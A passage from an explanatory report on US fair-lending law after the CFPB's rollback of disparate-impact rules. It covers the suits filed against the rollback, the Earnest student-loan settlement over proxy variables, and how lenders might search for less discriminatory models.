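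The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Courts have consistently read the Act in a way that helps the plaintiffs, but the bureau maintains that it doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as still under way when the second suit began.

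Lenders can't safely stop testing in the meantime. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns that disparate-impact liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. It advises lenders to focus their federal compliance work on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, but to keep doing disparate-impact analysis. Tests for proxies therefore matter more under the new rule, even though the bureau is now less concerned with unequal outcomes.

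In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its automated lending models. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had failed to test the models for disparate impact, and that using the average default rate at an applicant's college disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the company settled, no court decided whether using that rate was justified. The rate may help predict whether an applicant will repay, but it also depends on who attends the college. Like district in the invented lender's model, it may therefore be both a useful predictor and a proxy for a protected attribute.

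State officials can now penalize a national lender for not looking for disparities, while federal lawyers may object to how it corrects the ones it finds. The least risky way to search for a less discriminatory alternative is probably to vary only the permitted inputs and settings, use race solely to compare the results, and record a business reason for the model chosen. This approach excludes the candidate models that adversarial debiasing could add, and it may still not satisfy those who object to any consideration of racial balance.
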